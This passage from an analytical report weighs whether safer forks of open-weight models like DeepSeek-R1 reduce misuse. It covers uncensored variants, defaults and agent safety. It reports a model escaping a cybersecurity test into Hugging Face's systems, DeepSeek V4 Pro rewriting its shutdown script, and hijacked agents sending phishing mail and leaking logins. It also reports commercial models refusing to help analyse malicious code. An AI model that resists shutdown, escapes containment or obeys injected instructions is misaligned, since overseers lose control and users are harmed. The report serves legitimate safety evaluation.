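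The calculation covers only people who ask for something harmful. A model can refuse every HarmBench query and still give the wrong drug dose to someone who asked in good faith. Among RealSafe-R1's tests, TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring such errors, and the 32-billion-parameter fork raised the score from 64.3% to 71.9%. Microsoft lists medical advice as outside the intended use of MAI-DS-R1, and the company's harm test has no category for it.

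## Why people who intend harm can keep using the original

The earlier worked example set the switching share of people who intend harm at zero. That figure rests on the substitution argument, which has three premises:

- The original remains available after somebody publishes the fork.
- Going back to the original costs almost nothing.
- Uncensored variants are easier still to obtain.

If all three hold, a safer fork has no effect on deliberate misuse. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) reject a similar "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument about whether a developer should safeguard a new video generator when unsafe ones are already public. However, better pictures may attract people to a new generator, whereas a fork has the same abilities as its original.

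### Whether the original remains available

People who intend harm can keep using the original unless the sites that host it take it down. Such a takedown partly happened with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image generator that Runway released in October 2022. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) reported many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset that supplied training images for the Stable Diffusion models. "Legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of [the model] for download," Thiel told Fortune (2023).

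Version 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. It disappeared in August 2024, after two AI safety experts asked Hugging Face why it still hosted the model, as they describe in IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Runway called the removal a planned retirement of unmaintained research models, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, kept hosting version 1.5 and hundreds of models derived from it. The child-safety nonprofit Thorn found no sign that GitHub had acted either, according to its *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024). If sites keep hosting a model with that history, they are unlikely to remove DeepSeek-R1 just because somebody has published a safer copy.

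Users can also move banned models to another site. In May 2025, Civitai banned models made to imitate real people. Kamachee and colleagues report that users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

### What it costs to go back

Someone who runs models on their own computer can go back by downloading a different file, free of charge.

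If an application switches to the safer version, a user who wants to avoid it has to find another application, or another setting in the same one. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, identified 52 web services that ran on such models. Most offered erotic role-play, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. About 79% of the services let users choose between several models, and 71% also offered safety-trained or closed models such as GPT-4o, so a user refused by one model could often switch to another.

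Lin and colleagues found that for 85% of the malicious functions these services offered, the operators had picked uncensored models advertised for that same purpose. People who select models this way won't end up with a safer fork by accident.

### How easy uncensored variants are to get

The most detailed evidence on uncensored variants comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, which the company 10a Labs published in September 2026. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for dozens of keywords, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and collected everything that 15 prolific producers had uploaded. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 results and rejected about 30% as false hits. The remaining 12,360 repositories dated from January 2024 to early March 2026. They included 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies of such models, an average of 2.4 per original.

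Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and about 1,800 copies come from one producer's 192 models. Without that producer, the average falls to 1.9 copies per model. Hugging Face could therefore make uncensored variants harder to find by acting against a few accounts. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from the site, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its models persist elsewhere.

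The researchers also searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. GPT-5 classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous. Dolphin, a family of uncensored models, powers 499 of the applications (30%). The researchers attribute this mainly to Ollama, whose registry includes Dolphin, so a programmer can add it with one command. Of the applications, 43% mention Ollama in their documentation and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

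Convenience seems to matter more than the number of variants. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. That growth began in mid-2025, but the output of uncensored models jumped only in November, from about 89 new originals a month to about 338. This qualifies the premise that going back to the original model takes almost no effort. If slightly easier installation influences even people who write hacking tools, small obstacles may deter some of them, although an uncensored model is currently the easy choice.

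The GitHub figures are only a rough guide to actual misuse, because nobody checked GPT-5's classifications by hand and many of the applications may have no users. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to find again, and these applications had about 11,600 stars in total, or about seven each.

Uncensored variants may not be easier to obtain than the originals, since the same registries offer both. The argument holds even if they are only about as easy to obtain, because they comply more often. Lin and colleagues sent 55 harmful prompts to each of 84 uncensored models and 22 safety-trained ones. The uncensored models responded without refusing 69% of the time, compared with 23% for the safety-trained ones. For prompts about malware, the rates were 89% and 30%.

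Many people who intend harm may have already stopped using the original model. In Microsoft's tests, DeepSeek-R1 failed to fulfil more than half of the harmful requests. Someone frustrated by this has a reason to look for an uncensored variant. A safer fork of R1 can't affect people who have already switched to one.

### Why two studies count different numbers of models

Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, more than three times the 3,471 originals in the 10a Labs study, even though they stopped collecting in July 2025. They gathered 17,104 candidate models and recorded which models and datasets each one came from. They trained a classifier on these origins, using 1,218 models known to be uncensored and a similar number of safety-trained ones, then applied it to the rest. The classifier can identify an uncensored model even if its description never mentions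 that it is uncensored.

| | 10a Labs | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models published | January 2024 to March 2026 | March 2022 to July 2025 |
| What counts as uncensored | Someone deliberately removed the refusals | The model lacks effective safeguards for any reason |
| Compressed copies | 8,164, counted separately | 8,647, included in the total |
| All other models | 4,018 (3,471 originals and 547 mergers of several models) | 2,951 |
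| GitHub applications | 1,643 | 229 |
| Classed as malicious | 25% | 6% |

Most of the gap comes from the compressed copies. With these included in both counts, 10a Labs found 12,182 models and Lin and colleagues found 11,598. The two counts cover different periods and use different definitions, so the totals are this close partly by chance. Lin and colleagues included models that never had safety training, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which people had downloaded almost 20 million times. It accounts for about a ninth of the downloads in their study, so the download totals are a poor measure of demand for models with refusals removed. Their list also includes R1-1776, from which Perplexity had removed political restrictions.

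The two studies' findings differ more on applications. Two security professionals reviewed the 229 GitHub projects for Lin and colleagues and judged that most had harmless purposes and only 14 were malicious, all of them for sexual role-play or storytelling. 10a Labs ran a later, broader search, included projects that merely recommend an uncensored model, and relied on an AI classifier. The real malicious share may well be lower than 25%.

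There is less evidence from criminals. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 listings that involved uncensored models. Twenty of these advertised applications. In the other twelve, experienced users explained how to set up a free alternative to paid criminal chatbots, recommending 60 models in total. The sample is small, but it shows that people with little skill can get help from more experienced users.

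### Stable Diffusion 2.0 as a test

In November 2022, Stability AI, which had helped fund and develop the first Stable Diffusion models, released the safer version 2.0 while its less safe predecessor stayed available. The company had filtered adult images out of the new model's training data, according to its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*. A model that has learned to draw both children and pornography can combine them. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, told users that the company had to choose between preventing images of children and preventing pornographic ones, Fortune (2022) reported.

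Many users objected. The Decoder reported that a community that made AI pornography protested, and that Mostaque replied that users were still free to adapt the model themselves. Few people did so. Kamachee and colleagues later counted the models that people had built from each generation of Stable Diffusion and shared on Civitai. They also published the ratio of models tagged as sexual to other models, which is the basis for the last column.

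| Generation | Released | Adult images in training data | Sexual models on Civitai | Other models (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | August–October 2022 | Yes | 37,075 | 75,700 |
| 2.x | November–December 2022 | Mostly filtered out | 186 | 930 |
| SDXL | July 2023 | Apparently yes | 19,015 | 27,600 |

People who wanted sexual images stayed with the first generation of Stable Diffusion and later moved to SDXL. One Reddit user wrote that version 2.0 was "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW [not safe for work] content". In August 2024, nearly two years after version 2.0 came out, IEEE Spectrum reported that version 1.5 had been downloaded from Hugging Face more than six million times in a single month, more than any other image generator there. Hugging Face was then encouraging people to use Safe Stable Diffusion, a version that suppresses inappropriate images. A few months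 later, Thorn reported that models derived from version 1.5 were still the most popular way to generate abuse images with AI in online communities dedicated to child sexual abuse.

Kamachee and colleagues treat version 2.0 as a success for data filtering because people hardly ever used it for sexual content. The filter made version 2.0 safer per use, but this doesn't show that people made fewer sexual images overall, because the people most likely to cause harm used other models.

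The figures for models without sexual content, in the last column of the table, are more worrying for safer forks than the figures for sexual models. Of the non-sexual models built from the first two generations, only about 1% use the second. If people who wanted harmless pictures had switched, this share should have been much larger. However, counts of shared models are only a rough proxy for use, and Civitai attracts people who make pornography, so its other users may be unusual too.

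Ordinary users also had reasons to stay with the first generation. Version 2.0 was worse at imitating celebrities and particular artists, which Fortune attributes to a change in how the model processes text. Stability AI admitted in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that its filter had also removed many harmless pictures of people, so users had to work harder to get good results. The company loosened the filter within weeks, but this evidently did not win people back.

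Version 2.0 had two advantages over a third party's fork. The original's own backers released it as the next version, and they filtered its training data, which is harder to reverse than refusal training. But MAI-DS-R1 and the larger RealSafe-R1 models lost little of their originals' ability, so ordinary users have less reason to reject them than version 2.0. The version 2.0 case is therefore good evidence that people who want forbidden output stay with the original, but weaker evidence about everyone else.

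### Better models and ageing originals

One reply to the substitution argument is that the original will eventually lose its appeal, and people do move to newer models. 10a Labs found that the share of new uncensored models built on Chinese models, mainly Qwen, rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025.

As the original ages, people who intend harm can move to uncensored versions of newer models. One producer published such versions for 72 model families in 79 days, so they seldom have to wait long. Someone who leaves DeepSeek-R1 for an uncensored Qwen model would not have run RealSafe-R1, the safer version of DeepSeek-R1. In the formula, ageing therefore reduces the number of uses of the original but leaves the switching share at zero. The safer version also ages as quickly as the original. Ageing could help if the newer model resisted modification and had no uncensored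 variants, but the credit would then belong to the newer model's developer.

### Models too large to run at home

The cost of running a large model is a more promising obstacle. Even at four bits per weight, the full DeepSeek-R1 takes up about 335 gigabytes, more than eighty times as much as an eight-billion-weight model, so most people can't run it on their own machines. They have to rent servers or use an inference provider. An inference provider chooses which version to run, so if it replaces R1 with a safer fork, customers who intend harm get the fork too.

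People who use a model through another company's service might not notice if it were replaced with a safer version. Lin and colleagues describe an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users that ran two Dolphin models under invented names and included DeepSeek-R1 in its more expensive subscriptions. If the company that supplied R1 to this service had replaced it with a safer fork, users would have seen more refusals without knowing why.

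However, many people who intend harm don't need a model of that size. WormGPT, a chatbot sold on criminal forums, reportedly ran on GPT-J, which has six billion weights. About 41% of the repositories that 10a Labs found contain models with three to eight billion weights, which run on ordinary laptops. Anyone who wants a larger model can pay to use one. Venice.ai, which runs models for customers, commissioned an uncensored model with 24 billion weights and sells access to uncensored models, one of them for $0.20 per million word fragments of input. Others run models on computers that don't belong to them. OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* reports that researchers have found criminals exploiting poorly secured open models.

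The switching share is therefore above zero, but probably not by much. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a fifth of the uses by people who intend harm go through inference providers, a tenth of these providers' traffic moves to the fork, and half of the affected users stay there. The switching share is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1%.

Moving even 1% of malicious uses to a safer fork would be worthwhile. The worked example assumed 10,000 malicious uses a year and 0.1 harms per use. If 100 of those uses move to a fork that roughly halves the success rate, as MAI-DS-R1 did in Microsoft's test, about five harms are prevented. The same 1% share among a million ordinary sessions prevented 12. The estimate of five is generous, because someone who keeps meeting refusals is likely to change provider, and the highest-value criminals can afford their own hardware.

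### Opportunists and the applications they find

The strongest reply to this argument is that opportunists rarely choose a model themselves. If the company behind the chatbot they use has switched to a safer version, they use that version too.

Misuse can depend heavily on how easy a tool is to reach. In late December 2025, people began using the image-editing feature of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised pictures of others without their consent. At its peak, Grok was producing 7,751 sexualised images an hour, according to an analysis cited by Kamachee and colleagues. Open-weight tools that could do the same had been available for more than three years. Many of the people involved had presumably never looked for those tools, but used Grok because it was easy and already part of a social network. The case did not involve Grok's weights, and nobody knows how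 many of these users would have gone elsewhere if Grok had refused. Still, availability alone does not easily explain what happened.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that obstacles matter especially for sexual deepfakes because many of the people who make them are teenagers with little technical skill. They compare this with online piracy, citing a study that found that removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. Some casual users gave up looking for pirated copies, though determined users could still find them.

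The piracy comparison supports taking models down more than it supports publishing safer ones. Those search engines removed links to the illegal copies, but a safer fork adds an option and leaves the link to the original in place. People who gave up on piracy could also buy the same film legally. Someone who wants to humiliate a classmate has no acceptable way to get the same thing, so they either give up or look for another tool.

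Finding another tool may be easy. Commercial "nudify" services turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, and many of them run on open-weight models. The research firm Graphika counted more than 24 million visitors to 34 such services in September 2023. Thorn notes that children use them to bully other children, and police have arrested some for it. These users are opportunists, but the operators who sell fake nudes have no use for a model that refuses to make them, so the switching share for these services is zero. The same is true of applications built around an uncensored variant of a text model. 10a Labs found 110 GitHub projects that connect uncensored models to the messaging service Telegram, where anyone can use them without installing anything.

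Opportunists raise the switching share only when they misuse ordinary applications, since the share stays at zero in applications built for harm. In ordinary applications, it equals the share of deployers who have switched to the safer version, with each deployer weighted by how much its applications are misused.

In the earlier worked example, 60% of the opportunists' sessions moved to the fork, and half of the people it stopped turned to another model. The fork prevented 120 of the opportunists' 500 harms. If only 1% of the sessions had moved, it would have prevented two. A safer fork can therefore stop a good deal of opportunistic misuse, but only after the schools, shops and app makers that opportunists rely on adopt it for their own reasons.

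## Which accidental harms a safer fork could prevent

Schools, shops and app makers have their own reason to adopt a safer fork, because a model can harm their users even when nobody running it intends harm. It might give bad advice to someone in crisis, show a child something unsuitable or delete a customer's files. It might also follow instructions that an outsider has hidden in an email. The outsider intends harm, but the deployer and the user would both want a model that ignored those instructions.

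The substitution argument is weak for accidental harms, because nobody who runs the model wants the harmful behaviour back. Whether a fork prevents an accident depends on whether its makers trained it to avoid that kind of accident. The forks of DeepSeek-R1 mostly learned to refuse harmful requests, but many accidents don't begin with a harmful request.

### Advice to people in crisis

Someone who is thinking about suicide may never ask for anything that a safety test would count as harmful. They might say that they have finally found a way to stop being a burden, and a model that tends to agree with its users may approve. GPT-4o, a closed model, had this fault in April 2025 until OpenAI reversed the update that caused it. If an open-weight model had the same fault, an app maker using it would have to notice the problem and replace the model.

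To prevent self-harm, a safer fork would have to notice warning signs over a whole conversation, avoid endorsing the user's despair and direct them to help. A flat refusal is a poor substitute because it may end the conversation with someone who has nobody else to talk to. But RealSafe-R1's 15,000 training examples all end in a refusal. STAR-1's examples include self-harm as a category but, like RealSafe-R1's, they teach the model how to respond to harmful instructions.

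The safety tests have the same limitation. A model could pass StrongREJECT and HarmBench and still agree with a user who says that life isn't worth living, so a fork's low attack success rate is weak evidence that it handles these conversations safely. A better test would run long conversations with simulated users in distress and have clinicians grade the replies.

### Content that reaches children

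A general-purpose model usually has no information about its user's age. R1 can write a gruesome story or explain an extreme diet, and either might be acceptable for an adult. A homework app needs stricter rules than a tool for novelists, so a single fork can't suit both.

The published forks of R1 address content that their makers consider harmful to people of any age. Microsoft suggests fine-tuning MAI-DS-R1 for tutoring systems, but it measured the fork's safety with HarmBench, which doesn't test whether an answer suits a ten-year-old. But a stricter fork could refuse a pupil's questions about puberty or the Holocaust.

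An external filter suits this problem better. The deployer knows its audience, so it can set the filter for that age group and loosen it when teachers complain, without training a model. A fork made for children could still help by generating suitable answers, which a filter can't do.

### Destructive actions by agents

An agent is a model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files or send messages. Its mistakes have direct effects. An agent that misunderstands a request to tidy a folder may delete the only copy of a contract.

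*China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall) describes how an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026 and got into Hugging Face's systems. That model was closed, like GPT-4o, so a safer fork could not have prevented either incident. Known incidents may over-represent closed models, because a closed model has one operator and reporters know whom to ask when something goes wrong. An open-weight model has many separate deployers, which may not tell anyone what model they use. The two incidents therefore don't show how often open-weight models cause accidents in products.

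Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) more directly measures how often an agent interferes with its own shutdown. A deployer who sees an agent doing damage needs to be able to stop it. DeepSeek's model rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases without added guardrails and in 12% with them, a reduction of 70%.

DeepSeek commissioned this assessment, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek had no power to change the findings. A bigger problem is that the model often seemed to recognise shutdown tests as tests, so its behaviour in real work could be better or worse than either percentage suggests. The difference between the two percentages is probably more reliable, since the same model was tested both times.

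DeepSeek runs such guardrails on its own servers, and ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that they aren't included with downloaded weights. Anyone who downloads V4 Pro and adds no guardrails should therefore expect a result closer to the 40% figure. Under a policy it published on 3 December 2026, DeepSeek will retest its models without guardrails before releasing their weights.

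To prevent destructive actions, a fork would have to check with the user before any irreversible step, stay within its task and accept being stopped. RealSafe-R1, STAR-1 and MAI-DS-R1 were trained on written requests and answers, which offer little practice in any of this. Refusal training might not help at all, because a destructive action can follow from a harmless request such as "tidy this folder".

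A deployer can prevent many of these accidents without changing the model. An agent can't rewrite a shutdown script it has no permission to edit, and a deleted file can be restored from a backup. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that "safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model". His examples were an agent's permissions and sandboxes, which are isolated environments where the agent's mistakes can't affect anything important.

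### Agents that follow hidden instructions

An agent that reads emails or web pages may mistake text written by a stranger for an instruction from its user. An attacker can exploit this by hiding a command in a web page, an email or a calendar invitation. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* calls this agent hijacking. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models and is part of the US government's standards agency, NIST.

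In September 2025, CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, its update R1-0528 and V3.1 with the American models GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over their users' login details. R1-0528 also responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

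The gap is large, but it isn't a gap between open-weight and closed models, because gpt-oss is also open-weight. NIST also presents the work as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI, and that aim may have influenced which models it compared.

A public competition tested a wider range of models in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, without knowing which model they were attacking. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. The organisers asked the companies to turn off their external filters, so the results describe the models themselves.

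Every model failed at least once. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%, both closed models. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was in between at 4.8%, although it scored about as well as Gemini on graduate-level science questions. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on a model's family and training than on its ability. This is encouraging for makers of forks, because training is the main thing they can change.

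The researchers then collected 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model and ran them against all 13 models and two additional versions. Four of these models couldn't process images, so the researchers tested them only on the 2,449 attacks that didn't require images.

| Model | Weights | Collected attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 16% |
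| Kimi K2, with reasoning | Open | 30% |
| Kimi K2, without reasoning | Open | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 45% |
| Amazon Nova 1 Premier | Closed | 51% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Open | 53% |

Open-weight models were generally less robust than closed ones, but the best and worst closed models differed more than the two groups did overall. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of the attacks collected from Qwen worked on Opus.

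Even a low success rate can be serious for an agent that faces many attacks. If an agent faces 100 independent attacks in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, where *p* is the success rate of each. That chance is over 99% at the 4.8% success rate for attacks on Kimi K2, and about 39% at the 0.5% rate for Opus 4.5. The true figures should be lower, because participants could read the agent's conversation before they attacked, and real attackers usually can't.

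Some newer open-weight models resist hijacking much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model and type of attack, delivered by email, calendar event or document. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026.

Red teaming can reveal other weaknesses in a system that withstands known attacks, as CAISI had noted in earlier work, so CAISI also used software that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one attack route. The closed models also ran with their developers' external safeguards, while the open-weight models ran without any, so those safeguards may account for part of the gap between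 GLM-5.2 and the closed models.

A company that still runs R1 and worries about hijacking would probably prevent more hijackings by switching to a newer original model, such as GLM-5.2, than by switching to RealSafe-R1, a fork whose training did not address hijacking. However, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre processors, so a school with one modest server may not be able to run it.

### A copy trained against hijacking

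Refusal training offers little protection against hijacking, because the hidden instruction often looks harmless. For example, forwarding an invoice is a normal task for an email agent. The agent has to notice who gave the instruction, and a fork can learn this from different examples than those used in refusal training.

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) shows how to train a model to follow instructions in the user's message and ignore those in text from outside. The researchers took ordinary tasks, such as writing a recipe for a named dish, and inserted an unrelated instruction into the text that came with each task. The original model wrote one answer to the user's task and another to the inserted instruction. Training then made the first answer more likely relative to the second. The researchers labeled each part of the input so that the model could learn to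 distinguish the user's message from outside text.

When the researchers always put the inserted instruction at the end, the model learned to ignore whatever came last, which was sometimes the user's own request. It completed only 15.5% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test in which agents use tools such as email and banking. Moving about half of the inserted instructions to the beginning raised the completion rate to 84.5%.

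| Test | Llama-3.3-70B original | Trained copy | Qwen3.6-27B original | Trained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, attacks that succeed | 14.7% | 1.9% | 26.7% | 2.2% |
| InjecAgent, attacks that succeed | 53.8% | 0.5% | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| AgentDojo, tasks completed | 59.8% | 84.5% | 89.7% | 87.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 50.0% | 48.0% | 81.3% | 79.3% |

The trained copies lost very little ability. Llama completed many more tasks after the training, but that gain is specific to Llama, which had often failed to use its tools correctly before. The Llama copies are not third-party forks, because Meta developed Llama and also took part in this work. The training also worked on Qwen, another company's model.

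These results are for fixed attacks. Chen and colleagues also tried an attack that uses a model's weights to search for the most effective wording. On a test of simple instructions, it succeeded 98.1% of the time against the original Llama model and 47.1% against the copy. Such attacks are a realistic threat to any published fork, because an attacker can download the same weights and practise on them. In the competition, Meta's 70-billion-weight SecAlign model was among the open-weight models that Dziemian and colleagues describe as generally less robust. Human attackers who keep adjusting their wording are evidently harder to resist than a fixed list of attacks.

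An application also has to mark which text came from outside. If a developer pastes an email into the same message as the user's request, the model can't apply what it learned in training. A deployer who installs such a fork without changing the application may get much less protection than the table shows.

### Forks and external filters compared

A deployer who wants fewer accidents can leave the original model unchanged and add external filters, or guardrails, which can make a large difference. When Concordia AI attacked DeepSeek V4 Pro with jailbreaks that adapted to its answers, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the kind of risk. Guardrails improved its robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain for biological risks. With guardrails, V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models in the assessment, which included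 GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

Guardrails don't correct everything, and the developer's choice of original model still matters. V4 Pro was clearly more willing than the other models to persuade people on harmful topics. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Kimi K3* that early users reported seeing no safeguards against misuse in biology or hacking. Those reports are anecdotes about misuse, but a company that builds on K3 should probably not assume that Moonshot has already guarded against accidental harm.

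A filter has practical advantages over a safer fork. It keeps working when a developer fine-tunes the model behind it, whereas fine-tuning can remove a fork's added safety. It can log what it blocks, so the deployer learns about problems. The deployer can also update it when attacks change. Attacks change often enough that Gray Swan has repeated its hijacking competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A fork stays the same after release unless its makers train another version and users download it.

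The fork's main advantage over a filter is that it needs no extra software. A hobbyist who downloads a quantised copy to a laptop is unlikely to set up a second program. Chen and colleagues note that their training adds no computation when the model runs, while a filter that is itself a model takes time and memory for every check. The fork can also give a better answer, while a filter can only block a bad one, and this difference may matter more to a user in crisis.

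Suppose that the original causes harm at a rate *h*, that the fork prevents a fraction *a* of it and that the filter stops a fraction *b*. If the two fail independently of each other, a deployer who uses both is left with

> **remaining harm = *h* × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)**

The earlier example's assumed rates were 20 harms per 10,000 sessions on the original and 8 on the fork, so *a* is 60%. For *b*, we use 70%, the reduction in Concordia AI's shutdown test. Both percentages are illustrative because no filter works equally well against every accident.

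| What the deployer runs | Harms per 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|
| Original alone | 20 |
| Fork alone | 8 |
| Original with filter | 6 |
| Fork with filter | 2.4 |

The same fork prevents 12 harms for a deployer without a filter but only 3.6 for one that already has a filter. The second figure assumes, for convenience, that the fork and the filter catch harms independently. If the filter already catches everything the fork would have prevented, the fork prevents no additional harms. If the two overlap as little as possible, it prevents 6. Estimates that compare the fork with the unfiltered original will therefore be too high if many deployers already filter.

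A fork most helps people who would otherwise run the original model with no protection, such as hobbyists and small firms. It protects them only against the harms it was trained to handle, so a refusal-trained fork will help a small firm's chatbot refuse a request for a weapon but may not help it respond well to a suicidal customer. A company that plans heavy fine-tuning should prioritize a filter over a fork. A children's app needs a filter set for its audience, and a fork is a useful second layer if it doesn't refuse too many school questions.

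Agents that handle private data and read text from strangers should have both a safer fork and a filter. The fork should be trained to resist hijacking, not mainly to refuse requests. Chen and colleagues say their method complements detection, filtering and limits on an agent's actions. Those limits matter most where a single mistake could do serious harm. For example, an agent that can transfer money should need a person's approval for large payments, even if it has a fork and a filter.

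For some deployers, the original is the better choice. After the OpenAI model's intrusion, Hugging Face wanted an AI model to help it investigate. Hall reports that the commercial American models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code because of their safety restrictions, so it used a Chinese open-weight model. A fork trained to refuse anything that resembles hacking might also have refused. A security team can instead run the original in a sandbox, where the model can examine malicious code but cannot run it on the company's systems.

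## How defaults and distribution decide which version is used

Most ordinary deployers probably never compare versions of a model, unlike a security team that picks the original over a fork. A small firm that wants a chatbot checks what a model can do, what it costs and whether it runs on the firm's hardware, then takes the first copy it finds. That copy is the default, the version a user gets without actively choosing one.

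To compare the safety of two versions, someone has to learn that a fork exists and run both models through the same tests. The deployer gains little from this work, while users bear most of the harm if nobody does it. Model pages don't help much. On Azure's page for *DeepSeek-R1*, last updated in December 2025, Microsoft warned that the model was "less aligned than other models" and recommended a content filter, but the entry for safety evaluations was empty. The page also didn't mention MAI-DS-R1, Microsoft's own safer fork, which the company still offered in the same catalogue.

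### Who picks the version

The registry's default often determines which version a user starts with. On Ollama, a user who types only a model's name gets the copy tagged "latest", and whoever publishes the model there decides which size and format that is. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet for Ollama servers every day for a year, and six of the ten most common models they found carried this tag. A safer fork has a different name, so a user who types "deepseek-r1" does not get RealSafe-R1. Much of Dolphin's reach also comes from the registry.

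Whoever compresses a model also influences which version people use. *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study by SentinelLABS (the research arm of the security company SentinelOne) and the internet-scanning company Censys, found one four-bit format, Q4_K_M, on 48% of the Ollama servers it covered. SentinelLABS attributes this to hardware limits, though convenience may also contribute, because Ollama usually offers a four-bit copy by default. Many of these servers can't run a fork that has no four-bit copy.

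Companies that rent their computing often choose a model from their cloud provider's catalogue. Azure's customers can buy the models in its main selection under a single licence, without a contract with each developer, so using a model from outside the catalogue requires extra paperwork.

An inference provider can make the choice even less visible to customers. *Scheduled for Retirement*, a list of models that the cloud provider Phoeniqs is withdrawing, includes one called "inference-deepseekr1-70b". This was a distilled Llama model that the software company Red Hat had compressed to four bits. The documentation gave the full name, but customers who read only the product name would not have known which of several versions they were using.

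The application's developer makes the last choice, and people who use a finished chatbot get whatever model is behind it. Some applications let users add other models, but this takes some effort. According to TypingMind's *Access and Use Microsoft*, a guide for users of one chat application, anyone who wanted MAI-DS-R1 had to open an account with another company, verify an email address and obtain an access key. Someone with a particular interest in the fork would take these steps, but not someone who just wants help with a letter.

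### How strongly defaults influence people

The best-known estimate comes from *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), which combined 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, from studies that compared an opt-out with an opt-in. People get the option unless they decline it in an opt-out, but have to ask for it in an opt-in. The average effect was a difference of 0.68 standard deviations between the two groups' averages (*d* = 0.68). In the studies with a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by about 27 percentage points.

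The effect varied a lot around that average, and almost none of the variation was due to chance. Defaults had a clear positive effect in 46 of the 58 sets, no clear effect in ten and the opposite effect in two.

Jachimowicz and colleagues also tested for publication bias, which arises when studies that find no effect stay unpublished. They found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing. Adding eight studies to make up for the apparent gap raised the estimate to 0.80, but they advise caution because such tests are unreliable when results vary this much.

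Researchers also disagree about how well nudges work in general. Nudges, which include defaults, change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. In a 2022 meta-analysis of 447 effects, Mertens and colleagues found an average effect size of 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022) and estimated an average of 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, the group that includes defaults, they estimated 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. The evidence for and against any average effect in that group was about evenly balanced.

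This is weaker evidence against defaults than it first appears. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also found an average effect near zero, but they named defaults as an exception to their pessimism. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that both reanalyses assume the true effects of different nudges spread symmetrically around their average. About 91% of the published estimates are positive, so a symmetrical model centred near zero fits only if a great many negative results went unpublished. The same pattern would appear if most nudges had small positive effects and a few had large ones, and the data can't distinguish between the two explanations. Even in the critics' own models, the nudges that work have an average effect between 0.26 and 0.44.

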